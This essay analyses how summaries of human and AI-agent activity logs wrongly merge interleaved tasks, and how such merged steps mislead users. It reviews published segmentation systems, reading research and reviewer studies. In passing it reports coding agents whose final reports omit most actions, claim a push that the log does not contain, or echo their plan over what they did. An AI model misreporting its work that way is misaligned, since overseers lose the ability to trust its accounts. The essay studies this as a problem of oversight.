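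The diaries also show how much the number of task switches depends on what people consider a task. The stockbroker listed every client call separately. Another participant's entries for six hours included programming, preparing charts and editing documents for a meeting, attending it and then returning to the programming. That makes four switches if each activity is a separate task, but two if all the meeting work is one task that interrupted the programming.

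Participants reported in their diaries that they had initiated 40% of their switches themselves, while phone calls prompted 14%. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) point to another source of interruptions, notifications from software that keeps people informed and in touch with colleagues. But many switches would still occur if a computer blocked every notification, since another 19% in the diaries came from moving to the next item on a to-do list.

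Czerwinski and colleagues found that tasks people had to return to after an interruption lasted 120 minutes on average, compared with 45 for other tasks, and involved more documents (2.5 compared with 1.6). Participants also found them harder to resume. A summary would be especially useful for these tasks, and their actions are also more likely to be scattered across the log.

Both studies are more than 20 years old. A newer measurement comes from the 38 recorded work sessions that Jiang and colleagues analyzed in 2026. They looked for several behaviours that interrupt a straightforward sequence of steps, and measured the length of each episode in semantic actions, which are groups of consecutive events that together make one meaningful change:

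| Behaviour | Median length in semantic actions | Episodes | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to another task | 5 | 61 | 61% |
| Correcting an error | 9 | 143 | 89% |
| Searching to explore | 12 | 87 | 87% |
| Repeating something needlessly | 13 | 132 | 84% |
| Backtracking or revising | 14.5 | 34 | 53% |
| Trial and error | 15 | 52 | 66% |

The 61 task-switching episodes work out to about one per 42 minutes of recording. This is much less frequent than at the investment company, but each session recorded a person doing one assigned task, with little reason to do anything else. Most sessions contained a switch anyway, and ordinary working days probably contain more switches. The count may also be low because software found the episodes and a person then removed the unsupported ones, which corrects false alarms but does not recover missed episodes.

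Task switches were the shortest of the six behaviours. A summary could easily merge a switch of five semantic actions into the surrounding step, particularly if it covers an hour of work in ten steps. Most of the other behaviours are not task switches. Error correction was more than twice as common as task switching, and a summarizer that started a new thread at every correction would wrongly split many tasks.

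### Parallel work by agents

Jiang and colleagues studied 195 runs of three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They did not count task switches, but they describe one form of parallel activity. Sometimes an agent issued several tool calls before any results arrived. They call this common when Claude Code runs independent commands in parallel, but give no frequency.

Such bursts can make a log hard to interpret. When a burst contained more calls than results, Jiang and colleagues assumed that the earliest calls had produced no output and matched the remaining calls to the results in order. Suppose an agent reads a file, runs a test and writes a file, but the log contains results only for the first two calls. The rule would assign no output to the read, the file's contents to the test and the test's output to the write. If the log keeps each call's identifier, readers can match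 results to calls without guessing.

Parallel calls count as concurrent work here only if they serve different tasks. If an agent reads five files at once to fix one bug, all five calls serve the same task and the log contains no switch. The work would be concurrent if the agent also started a search for train times alongside those reads.

The same is true of subagents, which are agents that another agent launches to do part of its work. Two subagents that compare trains and hotels for the same trip can share a thread. If one books a train while the other files an expense claim, their work is concurrent.

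A log's contents also depend on which agents' actions the software records. A log of the main agent's actions might have only four entries for the two subagents, a start and a result for each. A merged log of all three agents could have hundreds of entries, with the two jobs alternating throughout. The short log has few switches because it leaves out most of the work. The merged log includes that work, but a summarizer has to separate the two jobs before writing labels.

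## How summarizers come to fuse separate tasks

A summarizer that keeps every step unbroken still has to choose where each step ends and what to call it. Published systems do this in several ways, each of which can put two tasks under one label. This section applies their rules to the twelve-action log, assuming the rail site and the expense form are open in two tabs of one browser, the chat with Sam is in a separate program, and the backup has no window of its own.

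### Merging screens that look alike

Wang and colleagues split a recording into pieces in two passes. The first pass computes the average squared difference between the pixels of each screenshot and the next. A large difference suggests that the person has moved to something else, for example from a browser to a code editor, so the program cuts the recording there. But zooming in on a page also changes most of the pixels, so this pass produces too many pieces. In the second pass, a language model compares neighbouring pieces and merges those that belong together.

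The main text of the paper describes the second pass as merging pieces with consistent states, tools and goals, but the prompt in the appendix doesn't mention goals. Its instructions are to identify the program at the front of each of two screens, such as Chrome or VSCode, and to answer YES if the programs are the same. A model that follows this prompt will merge any two neighbouring pieces from the same program, whatever the person was doing in them.

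On the twelve-action log, the first pass would cut wherever the visible page changes, giving seven pieces: 1–2, 3–4, 5–7, 8, 9, 10–11 and 12. The two backup entries stay with the train actions around them because the screen doesn't change, but no piece mixes the train with the expenses. The second pass then undoes this separation. It merges the first three pieces into one step, 1–7, because they are all in the browser. It keeps the chat reply (8) separate and merges the last three pieces into 9–12.

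If the chat with Sam were also in a browser tab, all 12 actions would be one step. The rule also separates actions that belong together. The office employee in Rome who copies a traveller's details from a spreadsheet into a web form switches programs with every copy and paste, so the rule would split one travel request into many steps.

This rule probably did limited harm in the study by Wang and colleagues, because each person had one assigned task and neighbouring pieces in the same program usually served that task. It would be riskier for an agent with several jobs. The agents in the study wrote code to do nearly everything, even design work, so a long stretch of agent activity may show only a terminal.

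Claude Code also groups calls by surface similarity when it summarizes several calls to the same service as "Called slack 3 times". The calls might serve different tasks, but this isn't a wrong merge because the label doesn't present them as one task.

### Instructions that require unbroken steps

Other systems include the contiguity assumption in their instructions to the language model. MAP, a system from Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, annotates a log at four levels. From lowest to highest, they are the input, such as a click; its effect on the interface; procedures, such as searching or editing; and goals.

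The prompt has the model divide the whole log into "contiguous task-level procedures" and give each one exactly one label. A new procedure starts when the objective changes or when the person moves to another application or web page. Pauses, retries and corrections do not start a new one. The model groups neighbouring procedures into goals. Each procedure must belong to exactly one goal, no group may "skip intervening steps", and a goal should normally contain more than one procedure.

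The rule about web pages works well on the example. If the rail site counts as one page, the rule produces the same seven procedures as Wang and colleagues' first pass. In order, they belong mainly to the train, expenses, train, chat, expenses, train and expenses threads. No two adjacent procedures share a thread, so any goal that covers more than one procedure mixes threads. If each goal covers at least two procedures, the model can form at most three goals, such as 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12.

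The model could avoid this by making every procedure its own goal, but the instructions discourage that. It might also identify 1–2, 5–7 and 10–11 as parts of the train booking, but it would not be allowed to record this. A model that follows instructions more faithfully could even do worse. Such logs occur in practice. Jiang and colleagues show a recorded session with three tasks, none of which was done in one unbroken stretch.

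Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues acknowledge that people may interleave several goals, and suggest that MAP may need additional or refined labels for such work. New labels alone would not be enough, because they would not lift the restriction on which procedures the model can group.

Their error analysis gives some indication of how the system behaves in practice. The percentages they report for the 136 errors at the procedure level correspond to these counts:

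| Type of error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary in a different place | 52 | 38.2% |
| Neighbouring segments merged | 50 | 36.8% |
| One segment split | 25 | 18.4% |
| Same boundaries, different label | 9 | 6.6% |

The system merged segments twice as often as it split them, although many of the merged segments were probably just coarser than the annotator's.

The analysis would miss some wrong merges. The annotators also divided the logs into unbroken segments, so if keeping a segment unbroken forced both the system and the annotator to include an unrelated action, the two would agree. The comparison also covered only procedures, not goals, where interleaving does the most damage in the example.

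Misreading individual actions does not seem to be the main cause of the errors. The procedure was wrong about as often when an action's lower-level annotation was correct (37.3% of actions) as when it was incorrect (36.2%), so more accurate descriptions of clicks would probably not improve the grouping much.

### Waiting for a task to finish

A summarizer can also keep adding actions to a step until it reaches one that ends the task. Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2020) use this approach in *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs* to find office routines that software could take over.

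Their program first removes the data that changes from case to case, such as a customer's name, so that filling in the "Full Name" field counts as the same action each time. It then draws a graph with one node for each distinct action and an arrow from each action to the one that follows it. When someone submits one record and starts another, an arrow leads from "Submit" back to "New Record" and closes a loop. The program then takes "New Record" as the start of a routine and "Submit" as its end.

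Finally, the program reads through the log. It opens a segment at a start action, adds every action that follows, and closes the segment at the matching end. It discards anything between segments as noise. While a segment is open, the program doesn't check whether each action belongs to it, so the first action of another task becomes part of the segment.

The program can't learn these markers from the twelve-action log because no task repeats in it, so suppose it learned them from earlier weeks. A train booking runs from opening the rail site to paying the fare, and an expense claim runs from opening the form to submitting it. The program opens a segment at action 1 and closes it at action 10, so the segment includes the beginning of the expense claim. Actions 11 and 12 come after the segment and neither is a start action, so the program discards both, and no step includes the agent's submission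 of the expense claim.

The simpler rule of de Leoni and colleagues cuts the log after each action that completes a routine, which splits the example into two runs, 1–10 and 11–12. Their program then counts how often each kind of action occurs in each run, and groups runs with similar counts as examples of the same routine. This cannot separate the actions in a mixed run, because the program assigns the whole run to one group.

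An abandoned task causes more trouble. If the agent had given up on the train before paying, submitting the expense form would be the only completion action, and the entire log would become one step. In a real company log that de Leoni and colleagues used, many executions had no proper end because the user had closed the window. They removed these executions before testing, which reduced the log from 13,001 executions to 6,142. This was reasonable because they wanted complete examples of each routine, but it means we can learn little from the test about unfinished work.

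The clearest experimental evidence of wrong merges comes from Leno and colleagues. One of them recorded 50 executions of each of two simulated office tasks: copying student records from a spreadsheet into a web form, and filling in reimbursement requests. They then combined the recordings once with all executions of the first task before those of the second, and once with whole executions of the two tasks alternating.

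| Order of the tasks | True segments | Segments found | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after the other | 100 | 100 | 0.078 |
| Alternating | 100 | 50 | 0.331 |

Edit distance here measures how much of a segment would have to change to match the closest true segment, so 0 is a perfect match. The results were the same whichever task came first. Leno and colleagues explain that the program could not tell the end of one task from the start of the other, so it merged the two.

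The reported score is what one would expect if every merged segment contained one complete execution of each task. A student record took 30.78 actions on average and a reimbursement request took 62.28, so a segment with one of each would average 93.06 actions. The closest true segment would be the reimbursement request, and matching it would mean deleting the 30.78 student-record actions. If the distance is divided by the length of the longer segment, the score would be 30.78/93.06, or 0.331.

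Each execution was an unbroken run, so the contiguity assumption did not cause this failure. Cutting the log at every switch would have recovered all 100 segments. Waiting for an end marker can thus produce wrong merges even in logs where the assumption is harmless. The experiment did not test the harder case in which a person leaves a task halfway through and returns to it.

One of the paper's other measures would have hidden the problem, because a summary can cover nearly all of a log and still group its actions wrongly. After finding segments, the program looks for sequences of actions that recur across them. With the setting that Leno and colleagues preferred, the similarity between these sequences and the true routines fell from 0.929 to 0.580 when the tasks alternated, but the share of the log that the sequences covered rose from 0.91 to 0.96.

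Leno and colleagues also tried the program on logs from two university employees who processed scholarship applications. It found routines that one employee confirmed as correct, but it found none for the other, because that employee kept switching between worksheets just to look at them. The switching may all have served one task, so this isn't clear evidence of wrong merges, but it does suggest that end markers become unreliable when people move around freely.

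### Treating another task as noise

Some actions in a log are irrelevant to what the person was doing, such as a click on the wrong menu. Verma and Counts designed WorkflowView to remove such actions gradually as it turns the log into a description and then into a label, a process they call progressive denoising. But an action from a second task can look just like a stray click, because both are unrelated to the actions around them and both may be brief.

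One of Leno and colleagues' examples of noise is an employee replying to emails in the middle of another task. A robot built to repeat the main routine can skip those replies, but a summary of the person's work should include them.

The second layer of WorkflowView adds to the problem because its prompt directs the model to capture the user's "primary intent" in a simple sentence or phrase. Given the twelve-action log, the first layer might leave out the backup and the chat reply. The second layer would then have a description of two tasks, with five actions for the train and four for the expenses. The prompt allows a sentence that mentions both, but "book a train to Lyon" fits the request for a primary intent better. If the model chose that label, it would omit the expense claim, which makes up a third of the log.

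Leaving out an action is a wrong merge only if a step still covers that action. If the summary lists only the train actions under "booked a train", the expense claim is missing but nothing has the wrong label. The claim does get the wrong label if the step covers the whole log, for example as a block of time in a calendar.

It is hard to say how often WorkflowView discards a real task, because Verma and Counts did not compare the layered approach with a single prompt, and each log in their browser test contained only one task. Their work on Microsoft Word provides a small hint. When they repeated the discovery of activity categories three times, the common categories, which covered more than 90% of the sequences, appeared each time, but document navigation sometimes became part of a broader category. The comparison is loose because these are types of activity rather than threads.

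Some products ignore activity based on how long it lasts. Timely's *Classic*, a help page for a time-tracking program, describes a setting that ignores brief interruptions, such as switching back and forth between two tabs or apps. The default is a middle level. A newer version of Timely's timeline lets users group entries separated by less than a chosen number of minutes.

These settings make a day easier to read, and users can change them. But a brief interruption can matter, as the reply to Sam would if it agreed to a deadline. The train booking and the expense claim would also look like quick alternation between two tabs, even though they are separate tasks.

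### One label for a mixed step

A label that names every task in a mixed step would avoid a wrong merge, but many systems don't easily allow one. MAP requires every action in a procedure to have the same label. In the Word study, Verma and Counts assigned each sequence of up to 30 minutes to one of 16 categories, so someone who spent the half hour reviewing comments and formatting would be counted under only one category.

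The simplest way to label a mixed step is to name the thread with the most actions. Applied to the groups from the example, this rule gives the following results:

| Grouping rule | Steps | Actions under another thread's label | Actions in no step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge neighbours in the same program | 1–7, 8, 9–12 | 5 | 0 |
| Unbroken goals with at least two procedures | 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 | 6 | 0 |
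| Cut after each completion action | 1–10, 11–12 | 6 | 0 |
| Wait for the matching end | 1–10 | 5 | 2 |
| One primary intent for the whole log | 1–12 | 7 | 0 |

The order of the rows would change with a different log, so the table is not a ranking. The counts also weight all actions equally. Merging by program misplaces only five actions, but one of them is paying the train fare, which ends up under the expense claim.

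Labelling each step by its majority task can remove another task from a summary completely. Suppose a log has 100 actions, and a summarizer divides it into ten steps of ten. If each step contains six actions for the train and four for the expenses, all ten labels name the train, and the summary omits all 40 expense actions. If the agent had finished one task before starting the other, four of the ten labels would name the expenses. The amount of work is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how finely the agent mixed the tasks.

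A language model may not count actions when it writes a label. In the example's three-step summary, "Booked the train" covers actions 5–10, but only half of them serve the booking. The label probably seems natural because the step ends with the payment. A model might also choose a label because of a distinctive file name or the last thing on the screen. These papers do not measure which thread a model tends to name, so the majority rule is best treated as a simplification.

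Building labels from other labels makes the loss permanent. Wang and colleagues write each higher-level goal by summarizing the goals below it, and report that this makes the higher-level goals more accurate. But if the lower labels omit the expense claim, the model has no information from which to restore it. The second layer of WorkflowView has the same limitation because it works from the first layer's description.

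Wang and colleagues used a language model to check their steps in two ways, but neither is well suited to finding wrong merges. The first check is whether the actions in a step match its goal. According to the appendix, it looks for actions that are irrelevant to the goal, but the printed prompt is more lenient: the model should answer YES as long as the sequence attempts to make progress. Actions 5–10 would probably pass as "Booked the train", since three of them advance the booking. In the study, 92.8% of steps from human work and 95.6% from agents passed.

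The second check is for modularity, meaning that each step is distinct from its neighbours. Its prompt mentions steps that combine several distinct topics, which is close to the definition of a wrong merge. But the main text describes the input as a list of step goals, without the actions, so a step labelled "Booked the train" looks like a single topic even if it contains other work. Human work scored 83.8% on this check and agent work 98.1%. People who reviewed the results mostly agreed with the model on both checks, which supports the scores as measures of general quality, but they don't measure the rate of wrong merges.

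### A test with interrupted sessions

The experiments in *FOCAL* come closest to a direct test of how language models summarize a log with more than one task. The simplest system in the comparison describes each screenshot separately, puts the descriptions in time order and has a language model write a summary divided into tasks. On the 320 sessions of work across several applications, it found the right number of tasks 72% of the time, slightly more often than the FOCAL system, at 69%. On the 100 sessions in which a short visit to YouTube interrupts a longer task, it found the right number only 3% of the time, compared with 81% for FOCAL.

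This result is better evidence that the system failed to reconnect a resumed task than that it merged different ones. Each interrupted session has two tasks. A model would count one if it merged them, or three if it treated the return to the first task as a new task. *FOCAL* does not report which error was more common, but in the one session it describes in detail, the simple system split the work into too many pieces, so overcounting seems more likely.

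Another comparison is more relevant to wrong merges. When FOCAL describes a screenshot, it gives the model earlier descriptions from the same task as context. The researchers built a version that assigned actions to tasks in the same way but gave the model earlier descriptions from every task. On the interrupted sessions, this version found the right number of tasks 80% of the time, almost the same as FOCAL, but it scored 0.30 for recalling key information, compared with FOCAL's 0.80.

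The recall score is c/(c + 2w + m), where c is the number of facts in the correct task's summary, w is the number attributed to the wrong task and m is the number missing. If six of ten facts are under the correct task, two are under the wrong task and two are missing, the score is 6/(6 + 4 + 2), or 0.5. The low score suggests that a summary of one task can include details from another even when the system has kept the two tasks' actions separate.

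*FOCAL* attributes the difference entirely to this kind of contamination, which seems too strong. On the sessions without a planned interruption, the version with shared context scored 0.42 and FOCAL scored 0.61. But another version that shared context and described every screenshot, instead of a selection, scored 0.66. Sharing context may therefore lower scores mainly when the model has few descriptions to work from.

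The experiments also show a weakness in text similarity, a common way of scoring summaries. On the same sessions, the simple system scored slightly higher than FOCAL on similarity (0.866 compared with 0.857) but recalled much less of the key information (0.38 compared with 0.61). As *FOCAL* explains, a summary that mixes up the tasks can still resemble the correct text because it contains most of the right words. If WorkflowView's logs contained several tasks, its average similarity of 0.91 would not show whether the summaries had wrongly merged them.

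All of these results come from one small language model, Qwen3 8B, run on a laptop. The interrupted sessions were short, averaging 16.5 actions. A frontier model would probably do better on logs of this length, but *FOCAL* does not test one.

### Merging in a screen-recording app

Dayflow, an open-source Mac app that turns screen activity into a timeline of the user's day, combines several of these choices. Each card in the timeline summarizes an activity. When the app uses a model on the user's computer, it extracts 30 frames from a recording, describes each one, merges the descriptions and writes a title. It then calls the model twice more to check whether cards should be merged and to merge them. When it uses ChatGPT or Claude, it takes a frame every 60 seconds, describes the frames in batches of ten, merges them into segments and generates cards.

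Merging is a separate stage in both versions, but the project's overview doesn't give the criteria for it. An earlier prompt for Google's Gemini models, shown in a proposed change to Dayflow's code, required a detailed activity log with "No gaps". Such a log can still alternate between two tasks, so the requirement doesn't by itself cause wrong merges. The risk of wrong merges comes later, when a model turns the log into fewer cards.

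Taking one frame a minute can miss a detour before any merging starts. If the reply to Sam takes 20 seconds and begins at a random moment, the chance that a frame captures it is one in three. Otherwise, the reply is missing from the model's input, and no grouping method could recover it from the frames. Dayflow's *Product details*, which the company reviewed in September 2026, confirms that the current version still uses periodic screenshots.

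Dayflow also highlights distractions, which should keep some detours visible. This works best when there is one main task and everything else is an interruption. It works less well for the train booking and the expense claim, because neither is a distraction from the other.

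## What a fused step leads users to believe

Suppose a user comes back to the computer and reads the summary of the twelve actions: "Searched for trains", "Booked the train" and "Submitted the expense report". The user could form false beliefs about the afternoon and act on them. Some can come from the labels alone, while others arise only if the user opens a step and sees which actions are in it.

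### Mistakes from reading only the labels

No label mentions a message, so the user may believe the agent never sent one. If the agent promised Sam some sales figures by Friday, the user won't know to prepare them and may even give Sam a different date. The user is unlikely to suspect the omission because the three steps cover the whole log.

An action's absence from an account of an agent's work is weak evidence that it didn't happen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared the final reports of coding agents with their logs in 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and on average a report referred to about one action in 11. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name broad types of action, such as reading or writing.

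The labels can also mislead users about how long each task took. Suppose every action in the example takes one minute. The two steps with train labels cover ten minutes, but the agent spent only five on the train. The step with the expense label covers two minutes, but the claim took four. Someone billing a client for the booking would charge for twice the actual time, and a manager might refuse to approve more bookings by the agent because it seems slow.

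A paused task can look finished. If the agent loses its connection just before paying the fare, the log ends at action 9. A summarizer that merges neighbouring screens from the same program would produce three steps (1–7, 8 and 9), and might label them "Train booking", "Message to Sam" and "Expense claim". From this order, a user could conclude that the agent completed the booking before it turned to other things, and approve the work without having a ticket.

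Users can also form this belief when the summary hasn't wrongly merged any tasks. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes a session in which the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but the log contains no command that would have done so.

### Mistakes from opening a step

A user who opens "Searched for trains" will find the hotel receipt there and may think the agent gave the receipt to the rail site. Misreading the purpose of an action does the most harm when the user wants to undo something. If the user cancels the trip and the software can reverse a whole step, reversing "Booked the train" would also delete the hotel amount from the expense claim. A user who opens only "Submitted the expense report" will find neither the receipt nor the amount, and may reopen a claim that needs no correction.

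Adjacent actions can look like cause and effect. In the second step, the agent replies to Sam and then enters the hotel amount, so the user may assume that Sam supplied the figure. If the figure is wrong, the user will ask Sam instead of checking the receipt, and the source of the error will remain.

The same step includes the start of the backup, just after the agent selects a train. If the user later learns that a confidential file left the computer at that time, they will probably suspect the agent. They might take away the agent's access to files while the backup program, which uploaded the file, continues to upload others. Conversely, users who get used to seeing backup entries among an agent's actions may not look closely at a file that the agent did upload.

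### Why readers connect the actions in a step

Research on how people understand stories helps explain why a mixed step might mislead. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) reviewed work on situation models, which are readers' mental representations of what a text describes rather than of its wording. Many researchers in the field regard building a coherent situation model as practically the same as understanding the text. A reader who approaches "Booked the train" this way will look for one situation that fits all six actions.

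Readers also seem to treat events as continuous unless the text signals a break. Zwaan (2013) summarizes experiments from 1996 that compared phrases such as "a moment later" and "an hour later". People took longer to read about an event that came an hour later, and information from before the gap was then less accessible. In long-term memory, events a moment apart were more strongly connected than events an hour apart.

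Later work is consistent with this. In the four experiments in *Temporal changes as event boundaries*, readers treated a change of time as the boundary between two events and recalled what came before it more slowly and less accurately. *Processing narrative texts* describes evidence that a reader's mental timeline follows narrated time when the text has no gaps, but not when it jumps forward.

Readers may take a new step in a summary as a break in the activity, as they would the phrase "an hour later", and assume there is no break between actions within a step. If so, a reader of the example would connect the reply to Sam with the payment of the fare, because both are in the second step, and separate the search for trains from the choice of a train, because they are in different steps. In fact, the reply was separate from the payment, and the search and the choice belonged together.

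When a link between events is missing, readers appear to supply one. *Text and picture integration during bridging information processing* compared short stories with and without an event linking the earlier events to the later ones. Native English speakers took longer to read the next sentence when the linking event was missing, presumably because they had to work out the connection themselves. A user might similarly infer a connection between the reply to Sam and the hotel amount.

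Readers notice when events don't fit together. In *The role of character goals and changes in body position*, people went through picture stories at their own pace, spending about three seconds on each picture. They spent an extra 0.44 seconds when a picture broke the chain of cause and effect, and an extra 0.15 seconds when the place or time changed. A user who finds a hotel receipt in a step labeled as a train search may therefore stop and question it. But the user has to open the step to see the receipt, and by then the label has already suggested a purpose.

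It is less clear what readers do after they notice a break. *Construction or updating?* outlines a debate over whether they revise only the aspect that changed, such as the place or a character's intention, or rebuild their whole model of the situation. If they revise only one aspect, a user could notice that the agent left the rail site for another page and still assume it was working on the booking.

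The evidence that a mixed step suggests false causes is more indirect, because reading times and memory don't directly reveal which events people believe caused others. Stories also differ from logs. An author usually includes events that have something to do with each other, while a log contains whatever happened on the computer, so two neighbouring entries may be unconnected. Once a summarizer turns the log into a few sentences, however, it looks much more like a story. Closeness in time is also a sensible clue to causation in everyday life, as when a light comes on just after someone presses a switch.

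### What studies of reviewers suggest

No published study appears to have compared what people believe after reading summaries of the same log with and without wrong merges, so the effects described above are inferences.

The closest controlled experiment concerns code review, in which developers check a proposed change before it becomes part of a program. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review changes to a small arcade game. The changes reorganized some existing code and added a new feature, and the researchers had planted three defects in the code. Half the participants received the changes as one request, and the other half received them as two.

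| Result (14 reviewers in each group) | One mixed request | Two separate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, in total | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms, in total | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements, in total | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant, and it was based on seven comments. Still, it fits the idea that people who review mixed work see problems that aren't there, like a user who worries about a hotel receipt in a train search. The experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that mixing tasks keeps people from understanding the work or finding real errors. The two groups understood the purpose of the changes about equally well.

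A wrongly merged step in a summary of an agent's work is probably riskier than a mixed code change. The reviewers could see all the code, and those given the mixed change recognized that it combined different things. A user who reads the merged step may never check the actions it covers.

Studies suggest that people checking an agent's work often accept a plausible account of it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart contained only two. In their second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the process, compared with 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because each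 format came with different tasks.

A wrong merge could make this problem worse by making a process look more reasonable than it was. A user who reads "Searched for trains, booked the train, submitted the expense report" has no reason to look further. If the summary showed that the agent actually left the booking half-finished to work on the expense report, the user might question it.

Easier access to the evidence may not solve this. In a third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant text and screenshots. The 12 participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this display and 73% with a more basic one. The researchers did not consider this a meaningful improvement. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the basic one.

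*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who did programming tasks with an agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that didn't show on the screen. Participants often missed the hidden defects but felt highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. A wrong merge resembles a hidden defect because the label "Booked the train" gives no sign that half the actions under it are for something else.

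### Do users need to know about detours?

This may not matter much in practice. Someone who asked for a train and an expense claim probably doesn't want to read about a backup, and every extra line makes a summary less useful. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* partly supports this objection. Reports from sessions whose code developers later changed or removed omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than reports from other sessions. Reports are usually very incomplete, whether or not the work later needs correction.

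This is a good argument for leaving actions out, but not for putting them under the wrong label. It also doesn't cover the expense claim, which the user asked for and which accounts for three of the six misplaced actions.

Leaving things out can also mislead if the reader takes the summary for a full account. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) describes a trial in which an older woman received daily summaries of her activity, written by a language model from sensor data, for about three months. She thought they were inaccurate, but a review of several days with the researchers turned up few factual errors. Her real complaint was that the wording made it look as if she did "absolutely nothing". For example, she pointed out that the trackers did not report when she left her apartment. This is one person's experience, but it illustrates how a factually correct account can still give the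 wrong impression of a day.

Whether a summary includes an action should depend on what the action affects, rather than on how long it took or whether it was part of the main task. Messages, payments and deletions should each have their own line because they affect other people or are hard to reverse, so the reply to Sam always appears, even if it took ten seconds. A routine backup can share a line with other background activity if the line names the program responsible.

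### Five ways to present separate threads

Once a summarizer has separated the threads, it still has to decide how to display them. The main options would look like this for the train and expenses log:

| Format | What the user would see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One list with task tags | Ten entries in time order, each tagged "train", "expenses", "backup" or "chat" | The train booking appears in four places |
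| Parallel lanes | Four rows, one per thread, along a shared timeline | It takes up space and leaves little room for explanation |
| One account per task | "Booked a train to Lyon", "Filed the hotel expense claim", "Replied to Sam" and "Backup ran" | The order of events across tasks is missing |
| Marked interruption | "Booked the train (paused to reply to Sam and enter the hotel amount; a backup started)" | It becomes unwieldy when tasks alternate often |
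| Plain counts | "12 actions, including 1 message, 1 payment and 1 form submitted" | It doesn't explain what any action was for |

A tagged list is the safest choice for a user who wants to check everything, but it is nearly as long as the log. Highlighting could make it easier to read. *A Time-Based Visualization for Agent-Based Codebase Interactions*, by Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, presents a tool that draws each of a coding agent's actions as a small mark on a timeline. Users can highlight one kind of action, such as editing files or running tests, while the others stay visible in gray. In a case study, this showed that one attempt to fix a bug included repeated tests of the edits and another included none. The tool filters by kind of action, but the same design could highlight every train action. The researchers have not yet tested the tool with users.

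Parallel lanes are better at showing what overlapped:

| Thread | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | ● | ● | | | ● | | ● | | | ● | | |
| Expenses | | | ● | ● | | | | | ● | | | ● |
| Backup | | | | | | ● | – | – | – | – | ● | |
| Chat reply | | | | | | | | ● | | | | |

Here the user can see that the backup was running when the agent paid the fare. If the payment page was slow to respond, the upload may be the reason. The user would easily miss that in a list with the two backup entries five lines apart.

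Timelines seem to help people answer questions about time. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that combines a feed of an agent's activity with a timeline of how long each part took. Eight people answered questions about finished runs in an average of 90 seconds each, compared with 145 seconds in an existing dashboard. For questions about how the agent had spent its time, they were 59 seconds faster. But each run had only one research task, so the study didn't test whether a timeline helps people tell tasks apart.

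The lanes also have to represent tasks. Solace's *Monitoring Activity*, a guide to a product for running teams of agents, describes four views of the same work: a flow graph, an ordered list, the raw events and a timeline for each agent. When one agent delegates work to another, the delegated task appears under its parent in the task list. A timeline for each agent separates the work if each agent has one job, but it will mix the train and the expenses if a single agent handles both within one task. To give each task its own lane, the system has to record which task each action belongs to, or there has to be some way to infer it.

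A separate summary for each task is the most compact format that still conveys purpose. *FOCAL* summarizes each task after the session ends, then joins the summaries. For work in progress, *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard for developers who run several coding agents at once. It has one card per task, arranged in columns for work that is done, running or next, and a row for each agent's window. The dashboard addresses problems reported by most of the 16 developers in the study, of whom 11 had found it hard to keep track of concurrent sessions and 15 had trouble reconstructing why agents had made certain decisions.

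With the tool, these developers completed an average of 5.7 out of six small programming jobs in 20 minutes, compared with 4.2 without it. They also reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Long and colleagues conclude that an overview of progress should give users a quick way back to the details of the work. The tool also helped to plan the jobs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the cards alone. It also had a record from the start of which session belonged to which job.

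Noting an interruption in parentheses within a step works well for a single detour, because the main task stays in one step and the user can still see what else happened. It works less well for the "Booked the train" example, where half of the step's actions would be in parentheses.

Plain counts, like those in Claude Code, don't imply that the actions shared a purpose. Augment Code's *Agent Turn Summary* (2025) gives the example "32 tool calls, 3 files modified", which users can expand for details. The company suggests using these lines to notice when a run involved more or less work than expected. That seems reasonable. A count doesn't show whether a task, such as booking a train, was completed, but it is a good fallback when a summarizer can't tell what a group of actions was for.

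### What grouping by task can hide

Suppose Sam's message said that the meeting in Lyon had moved to the following day, and the agent replied to confirm the new date. It had already selected a train for the original day, and two actions later it paid for that train anyway. One account per task would look like this:

- **Train:** searched for trains, selected one, entered the passenger's name and paid the fare.
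- **Expenses:** opened the form, attached the receipt, entered the amount and submitted the claim.
- **Chat:** confirmed the new meeting date with Sam.
- **Backup:** started and finished an upload.

Every line is accurate and correctly labeled, but the user can't tell whether the agent paid before or after it learned about the change. If it paid before, the user only needs to exchange the ticket. If it paid after, the agent ignored information it had just acknowledged, and the user should also correct its instructions or require approval for future payments. A tagged list would show that the agent paid after, since the reply is action 8 and the payment is action 10.

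The four accounts leave the order of actions across tasks almost completely open. Threads of five, four, two and one actions can be combined in 12!/(5!·4!·2!·1!), or 83,160, different orders without changing the order inside any thread. All of these orders would produce the same four accounts.

A user who doesn't know the order in which tasks happened may assume it was the order they expected. Agents' reports show a similar tendency. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more the sequence in its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. A user who compared such a report with the plan could easily conclude that the agent had followed it.

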